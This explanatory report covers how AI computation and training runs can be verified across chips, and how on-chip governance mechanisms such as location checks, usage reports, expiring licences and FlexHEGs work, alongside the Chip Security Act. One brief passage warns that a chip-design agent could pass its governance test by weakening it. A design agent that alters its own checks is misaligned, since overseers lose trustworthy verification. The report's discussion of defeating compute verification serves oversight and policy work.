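A verifier can check a computation without owning the type of chip that ran it. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that imitates each rounding step of four types of Nvidia GPU. For the feed-forward blocks of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced every value from all four. It also reproduced all 71 million values compared in an attention block. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, checking 3,200 typical conversations a day would occupy about three server CPUs for the arithmetic alone. Imitating the rounding would probably require at least ten times as many CPUs.

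Exact matching makes rounding errors useful as evidence. An operator that secretly added its own work to a batch would change the batch size, which can change the rounding in everyone else's answers. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence, so a treaty inspector might prefer ordinary kernels even where a customer would not. Even ordinary kernels give incomplete evidence, because in Cankaya's tests the batch size stopped affecting prefill once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens.

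Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, but they remain far too slow for routine use. Ong and colleagues estimate that with one such system, a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to check.

### Verifying a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using recomputation to enforce rules on large training runs. The proposal works as follows:

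1. At random moments, each chip's firmware saves the part of the model's weights it holds and records a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the saved weights.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the settings, the training data in order and regular copies of all the weights.
3. An inspector picks some chips and asks for the transcript that produced the weights they saved.
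4. On computers that both sides trust, they rerun short stretches of the training and check that the result is close enough to the next saved copy.

The check in step 4 is

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

where Wᵢ₊ₖ is the developer's copy of the weights, W′ᵢ₊ₖ is the result of retraining for k steps from the copy Wᵢ, and ε is the tolerance for rounding. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide well enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a very large run within 30 days of its completion.

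The tolerance is a weakness here too. Researchers have forged transcripts that passed earlier checks of this kind, and Shavit described finding a secure version as an open problem.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) eliminated the tolerance when auditing small models. The trainer and auditor both calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each operation, which removes most differences between their results. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down. The trainer logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies those choices.

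This produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU. If a trainer cheats, the auditor can find the first wrong step by repeatedly halving the range in which the two runs first diverge, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million saved copies of the model. But the largest model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million weights, and Kimi K3 has about 24,000 times as many. AI accelerators are also much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at the low-precision arithmetic used to train large models.

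Exact matching in low precision would avoid that drawback. Some training kernels still let cores add numbers in a random order, but Cankaya notes that alternatives exist and that developers of leading models already prefer them. Developers also have their own reasons to want exact results. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement-learning tests, small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them made the model's reward collapse partway through. When the two matched exactly, training went smoothly. Nobody has yet shown that an outsider can verify the training of a large model this way.

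### How different the chips can be

Most of these methods have been tested on more than one type of chip, but the differences between those chips were fairly small.

| Method | Chips compared | Difference allowed | Scope of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | A100 and RTX 4090 | 38 of 128 exponents, and small differences in the mantissas | Three models of similar size to Llama 3.1 8B |
| Activation-DiFR | A100 and H200 | Set from the range seen in honest runs | Three models with up to 30 billion weights |
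| Cooper and colleagues' kernels | A100, L40S and H100 | None in the weight-matrix multiplications | Three models with 3 to 8 billion weights |
| Cankaya's emulator | A CPU imitating A100, L40, L40S and H100 | None | One model with 4 billion weights |
| Srivastava and colleagues' training method | A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti | None, given the rounding log | Models with up to 117 million weights |

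Every accelerator in the table is an Nvidia GPU. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) includes Huawei's Ascend 910, but it studies how much outputs vary, not whether a verifier with one company's chip can check computation run on another's. Cooper and colleagues call exact matching across vendors an open problem.

Even modest differences between chips make cheating harder to detect. When the provider and verifier both used H200s, Token-DiFR could reliably detect that Qwen3-30B-A3B was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The standard version of the test could not detect this change when the accepted range included honest runs from A100s. To detect an 8-bit KV cache in the same model, Activation-DiFR needed less than one byte of evidence per token when both used H200s, but 7.25 bytes when the provider used an A100. Changing the software can affect results as much as changing the chip.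 An honest run of the model in different serving software differed from the reference about as much as a run with an 8-bit cache did.

Cooper and colleagues get exact matches by avoiding the matrix units, whose rounding varies between generations of GPU. Their kernels use the ordinary arithmetic units and fix the order of addition for each matrix shape. On an H100, the ordinary units have about a sixteenth of the matrix units' peak speed, so this method would slow prefill and training considerably, and decode less.

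### How co-design could make verification easier

Jalapeño's explicit control over data and timing should make it easier to keep additions in a fixed order, though OpenAI doesn't claim that the chip gives repeatable results. Even on predictable hardware, a kernel can add in a different order when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab points out that services running on TPUs and CPUs have the same problem.

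Architecture lock-in would also save verifiers some work. Cankaya found that the emulator already covers every kind of arithmetic a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model uses. State-space models combine numbers in a different pattern, so a verifier would have to extend the emulator for them. But much of the work on the emulator was specific to chips and kernels rather than to the transformer. For instance, Cankaya had to catalogue which kernel Nvidia's software library picks for each matrix shape. Verifiers may therefore benefit more if most models run on one vendor's chips than if most models share an architecture.

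### How co-design could make verification harder

Private number formats are a problem for tolerance-based checks. Suppose a company honestly runs a model on its own chip in a private 4-bit format, and the verifier recomputes the answers in 16 bits on a GPU. The results would differ much as they would if the company had secretly compressed the model, and TOPLOC and DiFR are meant to detect that kind of compression. A verifier who knew the format's exact rules could imitate it in software.

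Outsiders can sometimes work out such rules. Nvidia doesn't fully document the arithmetic in its matrix units, so Badash and colleagues tested them with carefully chosen numbers. In one test, they added 1, −1 and a tiny number, shrinking the tiny number until it vanished from the result. The point at which it vanished showed how many bits the unit keeps.

Such tests require access to the chip. Anyone can buy or rent an Nvidia GPU, but OpenAI plans to use Jalapeño inside its own infrastructure. Without OpenAI's cooperation, a verifier could not recompute Jalapeño's outputs on the same hardware or study its arithmetic. OpenAI could lend the verifier some chips or provide a simulator that reproduces the chip's outputs bit for bit. Chip designers already need a precise definition of correct results to test their circuits, so such a simulator might not take much extra work. The verifier would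 still have to compare the simulator with real chips on unexpected inputs.

AI-written kernels add a record-keeping problem. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two kernels can each give repeatable results that differ from the other's, so records must identify which kernel ran. A single kernel's results needn't vary from run to run. Of the 100 GPU kernels in a collection that *RESOLVE* (2026) examined, only one used floating-point addition in which cores update a shared total in no fixed order.

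An operator that replaced a kernel every week would have to keep 52 versions so that a verifier could check a year of outputs. Storing them is easy, but a verifier using an emulator would have to work out the order of addition in each one. A rule could require every new kernel to reproduce the old one's results exactly, but that would rule out many speedups, since fast kernels are often fast because they divide sums differently. AI could also reduce the verifier's work by writing an emulator for each new kernel and testing it against the kernel itself.

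### What a hardwired model would prove

Hardwired weights would make it much easier to establish which model ran. Taalas's HC1 contains the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so a verifier who knows that an answer came from a genuine HC1 knows which main weights produced it, without recomputing anything. The verifier would still need a record of the prompt, the sampling settings and any adapter the operator loaded.

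The chip's speed could help to identify it, although nobody appears to have tested this inference. At its reported speed of about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, an HC1 would write 1,000 tokens in about 0.06 seconds, while an H200 would need more than four seconds. If a verifier sent unexpected prompts and got the right model's answers that quickly, the operator would almost certainly have a specialised chip. This evidence would weaken once chips with loadable weights reached similar speeds.

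This test would also cover only the verifier's own prompts. An operator could send those to the HC1 and everyone else's to a different model on GPUs. Linking every answer to the chip would require the chip to sign its outputs with a secret key, and the verifier would have to trust both the key and the chip's design.

A chip with hardwired weights can't train another large model, so inspectors enforcing limits on training could stop checking it after confirming that its weights were hardwired. They would still have to account for every programmable chip the operator owned.

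## Governance functions built into chips

An on-chip governance mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) that reports on or limits how people use it. For example, a chip could keep a trustworthy record of where it was and how much work it had done, which would make verification easier.

Aarne, Fist and Withers introduced the term "on-chip governance" in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They argued that export controls must be very broad to work on their own, which harms American firms and encourages supply chains that avoid the United States. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) examined licences that expire and limits on linking chips. According to the security blog struct (2024), both reports combine tamper detection with remote attestation, in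 which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about its identity and software so that a distant computer can check the statement.

| Mechanism | What it measures or limits | What the chip needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | How far the chip can be from known servers | A secret key, and firmware that answers requests |
| Signed usage report | How much computation the chip has done, and of what kind | A secret key and protected counters |
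| Expiring licence | How much the chip can do before someone renews its permission | A protected meter, and a circuit that stops or slows the chip |
| Limit on linking chips | How many chips can exchange data at full speed | Network hardware that connects only to approved chips |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Any rule that officials can write as a program | A separate processor, a tamper-proof enclosure and control over the chip's data |

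### How the mechanisms work

In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a request and times the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from the chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away, would need at least 27 milliseconds to answer.

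Real networks are slower than light, so one server gives only a loose limit on the chip's distance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes checks with a dozen or more servers and gives their median accuracy as about 60 miles, which is nearly always enough to identify the country. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* calls such timing methods the most promising approach. They depend on the chip's secret key, which someone with physical access might extract. To address that weakness, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* presents a method that identifies a GPU by small physical differences instead. The method recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests.

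A signed usage report could help a verifier estimate the size of a training run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues discuss such reports in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), along with limits on how many accelerators an owner can connect. If a chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second and training achieves 40% of that, 10,000 connected chips would need about 289 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, while a connected group of 256 would need about 31 years. The limit would be less effective if developers could train well with little communication between groups.

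A chip with an expiring licence works until it uses up an allowance, then needs a new licence signed by whoever controls the licensing. It doesn't need a constant network connection. The simplest version would use security hardware that chips already contain, but a sophisticated physical attack could target that single point. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each of which checks for a current authorisation.

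A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could replace these separate functions with one programmable supervisor. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that officials be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which a tamper-proof box holds the AI chip and a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The processor could enforce limits on total computation or dataset size, and prove that the operator followed the rules without revealing the data.

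*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a three-part study of building governance functions into chips, written for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, covers guarantee processors, secure enclosures, cryptographic hardware and encrypted links between approved chips. Engineers could build these parts into new accelerators or add them to existing ones. One design puts a checkpoint, called an interlock, between the chip and the network, and might repurpose the existing network interface to do this. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the greatest advantages in international agreements, because one country could prove to another what its chips had done and what they would be able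 to do.

FlexHEGs could also verify a model's architecture. In principle, a regulator could use this to enforce a limit on opaque serial depth, the amount of sequential reasoning a model can do without readable intermediate steps. But a rule that accepts only familiar architectures would add to lock-in, because the inventor of a new one would have to persuade the regulator as well as the chip makers.

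### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location tool

Location checks are the only one of these mechanisms close to becoming a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill covered high-performance AI chips already subject to US export controls (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called this a new escalation in the US-China rivalry.

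Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, adds that his approval was the last one needed to attach them to the defence bill. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

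*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. Both location checks by ping and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify, and the department would choose between them. Companies would also have to report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations.

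Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that periodic audits might give owners time to hide chips and that inspections should be random. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. The department would have up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to require them. Even then, the rules would apply only to chips abroad, so they would not affect a training run inside the United States.

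Nvidia has meanwhile started to require location checks itself. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use Fleet Intelligence. This tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

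The practical effect is still unclear. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of covered chips and no penalty for customers who refuse. It also cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. These methods can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is using a chip remotely.

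### Governance as a constraint on the search

A circuit that signs usage reports makes a chip neither faster nor cheaper. A search that minimises cost per token will therefore leave it out, much as Samartha and colleagues' agent removed a normalisation unit that its workload never used. To keep the circuit, designers can add a hard constraint to the joint search over models (a) and chips (h):

choose a and h to minimise cost(a, h), subject to quality(a) ≥ target and governance(h) = pass

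Here governance(h) passes only if the chip has every required function and each one works. With invented costs, the search might consider three chips that run the same model:

| Chip | Cost per million tokens | Signed usage reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | No |
| B | $1.06 | Yes, added to chip A |
| C | $1.01 | Yes, with the rest of the chip redesigned around them |

An ordinary search picks chip A because it is a cent cheaper than chip C. A search that requires the reporting circuit picks chip C, which costs 1% more than chip A. A company that added the circuit to chip A would get chip B instead and conclude that governance raises costs by 6%. Co-design can therefore make governance cheaper once a law or a large customer requires it.

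Adding a penalty for the missing function is less reliable. With a penalty of half a cent, chip A would still win. Designers would have to know roughly what the function costs to set a penalty large enough to keep it.

The constraint also needs a test that covers many workloads. If the test covers only a few, the search may find a counter that is accurate on those and wrong on others. The test should also run in software that the design agent can't edit, so that the agent can't pass by weakening the test.

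Functions that delay a chip's data could be harder to keep. If an interlock adds one microsecond to each exchange between chips, and generating a token takes 160 exchanges in a row, the interlock adds 0.16 milliseconds per token. At the top speeds OpenAI measured with DeepSeek R1, that would add about 3% to the time per token on Nvidia's GB300 but 11% on Jalapeño, because Jalapeño generates each token much faster. As designers get better at removing other small delays, such an interlock will take up a larger share of the time per token.

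### New chips and installed chips

Faster design can bring a new function to market sooner, but the gain is limited because design is only part of the schedule. OpenAI designed Jalapeño in nine months, and most of the chips are due about two years after tape-out. Halving the design time would save four and a half months out of nearly three years.

Chips already in data centres would still lack the function. If the number of chips in use grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires any, the share that has the function t years after every new chip includes it is

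share = 1 − 1/gᵗ

If the fleet doubles every year, the share of chips with the function is 50% after one year and 87.5% after three. But if the fleet started with 10 million chips, those chips would still be in it without the function, and a regulator would need inspections or some other means to account for them.

Delays in writing rules can matter more than delays in design. Under the March version of the Chip Security Act, stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until four years after enactment. If the number of chips in use doubled every year until then, about 94% of them would have been installed after the law passed.

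Firmware updates can add some functions to older chips. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie, a co-author of the FlexHEG reports and a former Intel firmware engineer, estimates that adding location checks to Nvidia's chips would not take much work, since the chips already have the necessary communication hardware. According to an Nvidia technical page, Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of GPU but offers signed attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on Hopper chips such as the H100. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s, so the lack of attestation on Hopper may be at least partly due to software.

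### More companies with their own chips

Nvidia's market share has so far given governments a convenient point of control, because one company can change the firmware on a large share of the world's accelerators. Co-design makes it easier for other companies to stop relying on Nvidia. Axios reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their own chips, and that Anthropic is considering designing its own.

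Each new chip design gives inspectors more to examine. If eight companies each release a design every year, inspectors have to examine sixteen designs every two years, compared with one if a single company releases a design every two years. Some of these chips, like Jalapeño, won't be on sale for outsiders to study.

Usage reports from different chips would need a common unit. A chip that performs 4-bit operations can report a far larger total than one that performs 16-bit operations, even if both train the same model. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count operations that a chip skips because a weight is zero. A rule based on a transformer's matrix multiplications might measure a new architecture inaccurately, so regulators have a reason to consult model designers before they choose the unit.

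Inspectors could have less work if several companies put the same security module, called a guarantee processor, next to their own accelerators. They could examine the processor once and then check how each company had connected it, but a flaw in the processor would affect every company's chips. Manufacturing may offer another point of control, since only a few factories can make advanced chips and every new design has to go through one of them.

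### How firmly inference-only chips separate serving from training

If many companies served their models on inference-only chips like Jalapeño, a regulator trying to limit training could focus on the smaller number of chips that can train models efficiently.

Training a model places different demands on a chip than running one. Training needs backward passes, which compute how each weight should change, and it usually needs more precise arithmetic. With a common optimiser, it also takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, compared with half a byte for running a model with 4-bit weights.

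But a chip designed for inference may still be able to train models. A backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and Jalapeño is programmable enough to run a video game, so it could probably perform backward passes, though more slowly. OpenAI has published no figures for this. A regulator would need to know how much slower and more expensive such training would be before treating the chip as harmless. Hardwired weights separate inference from training much more firmly, because no program can change them.

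Reinforcement learning weakens the separation further. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, so it can run on inference-only chips.

A rough calculation shows how much of the work this could cover. Generating a token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses, and training on it takes about six. Suppose utilisation is 5% in generation and 40% in training. The chip time is then in proportion to

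generation: 2 / 0.05 = 40

training: 6 / 0.4 = 15

On identical chips, generation would take 73% of the total time. If the developer trained on only one in every four answers, generation would take 91%. The utilisation figures are assumptions, and large batches would reduce the gap, but generation can plausibly take most of the time.

In the first example, moving generation to inference-only chips would let the same training chips process 3.7 times as many answers. A limit on the number of training chips would therefore restrict reinforcement learning much less than it appeared to. The limit should work better for pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text, because every pretraining token needs a backward pass.

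Signed records of when each chip loaded new weights could help an inspector distinguish chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning from chips that serve customers. Chips used for reinforcement learning need updated weights repeatedly, whereas a chip serving customers may run the same weights for weeks. This is an inference from how the training works, and an inspector would need to allow for ordinary reasons to change models, such as a shift in demand.

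### Could specialised chips restrict which AI systems can run?

An online forum commenter who works on accelerators takes the idea of control through specialisation much further. The commenter argues that chips built for large transformers, low-precision arithmetic and clusters with limited bandwidth are becoming widespread, so a dangerous AI system with a very different or much larger design might have no suitable hardware to run on. On this view, building specialised chips early is safer than leaving a large stock of general-purpose chips that someone could use after a sudden breakthrough in algorithms.

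Another participant replied that a boom in specialised chips would probably increase the supply of flexible ones too. Factory owners will make whatever sells, and new factories can switch products. Even if the new factories make only specialised chips, they take that business from older factories, which then have capacity for other kinds. Higher spending also helps suppliers improve their equipment and lower costs for the whole industry.

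The reply seems stronger, partly because today's chips aren't very restrictive. Companies have already replaced most of the full-attention layers in some large models without new kinds of chip, and AI systems can write kernels for new operations. A dangerous system might also be a transformer, which would run well on the chips in question. The argument works better for chips with hardwired weights, which can't run an arbitrary new model, but they make up a tiny part of the world's accelerators.

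### Trusting designs written by AI

A governance function is useful only if the circuit does what its designers claim. Architect Labs supports its claims about the AI-designed Redwood chip with test coverage above 95% and with formal verification that its AI system also wrote.

In a design with a million lines of code, 95% coverage could leave 50,000 lines that no test ran. Even 100% coverage would not mean that a circuit is correct, because a line can work for one input and fail for another. A handful of tests might run every line of a unit that adds two 32-bit numbers, but testing all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second.

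A formal proof can cover every possible input. It might establish that an adder always gives the right sum, or that a secret key never reaches the chip's output. But it establishes only the stated property, under the stated assumptions about the rest of the system. It doesn't cover properties nobody listed, such as keeping the key secret when power runs low. A proof about the RTL also doesn't show that the factory made the circuit the RTL describes.

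Using one AI system for both the design and its tests adds another problem. If the system misunderstands the specification, it may make the same mistake in both, and the tests won't catch it. Cui and colleagues avoided this by having people define correct behaviour and keeping the checking software away from the agent. Architect Labs used commercial test tools as well as its own, which provides some independence.

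Deliberately hidden circuits are harder to find than accidental errors. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats from the design stage to the factory. It finds that no existing technique gives enough protection and recommends several layers of defence.

Layered checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden circuit, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will, but the chance stays at 50% if all three share the same blind spot. AI-written designs could make shared blind spots more common, especially if most companies use the same few models to write and review their circuits. This is most concerning for chips meant to limit AI systems, where it would be sensible for people or unrelated tools to write and check the key properties.

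### Objections and replies

Location and usage records can expose business secrets. Monthly usage totals might reveal to a competitor that a company had begun a large training run. Supporters reply that a chip can sign a narrower statement, such as that its total stayed below a limit. O'Gara and colleagues add that location checks could reduce the burden on honest owners by giving them an easy way to show that they haven't passed their chips on. The risk also depends on who receives the records, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't said whether the US government will get Fleet Intelligence data outside audits.

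Security experts and foreign governments also worry about what else a control function could do. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over claims that its chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the law, says the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. However, the clause it quotes only prevents the Act from being read as requiring functions that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and doesn't ban companies from adding them.

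The reply also covers only location checks. Expiring licences and off-switches are meant to stop chips from working, so an attacker who gained control of them could shut down an entire data centre. Spreading thousands of security blocks across each chip would make the off-switch harder to remove, but it wouldn't protect against someone who had stolen the authority to issue licences.

The struct blog compares these mechanisms to digital rights management, the copy protection used on films and games, because both enforce rules on a device that someone else owns. The comparison is a good reason not to rely on a chip alone when its owner has years to study it. Where a government has agreed to inspections, however, evidence of tampering would give inspectors a reason to visit even if the mechanism had failed.

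Industry groups have objected to the cost and difficulty. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). AI Frontiers cites research showing that fewer than 500 servers could track chips worldwide with good accuracy.

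Those figures support cheap location checks, but not the more ambitious mechanisms. A FlexHEG needs new hardware, and the cost would be hardest on small chip makers. If design and certification cost $10 million, the earlier break-even formula implies that a specialized chip that cuts running costs by a factor of 1.5 would need another $30 million of spending to justify that cost. Governance rules could therefore strengthen architecture lock-in unless small companies can buy a shared module or get an exemption. Aarne and colleagues recommend that the US government use advance purchase commitments to reward better chip security, which could also help with this cost.

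The hardest objection to these controls is that anyone who can issue licences for most of the world's accelerators could decide which companies and countries get to use advanced AI. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring cryptographic consent from several parties, which prevents one government from issuing licences alone. But if five governments must all sign each renewal, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If any three of the five can sign, a shutdown takes three refusals, but three governments can also authorise a use that the other two consider dangerous.
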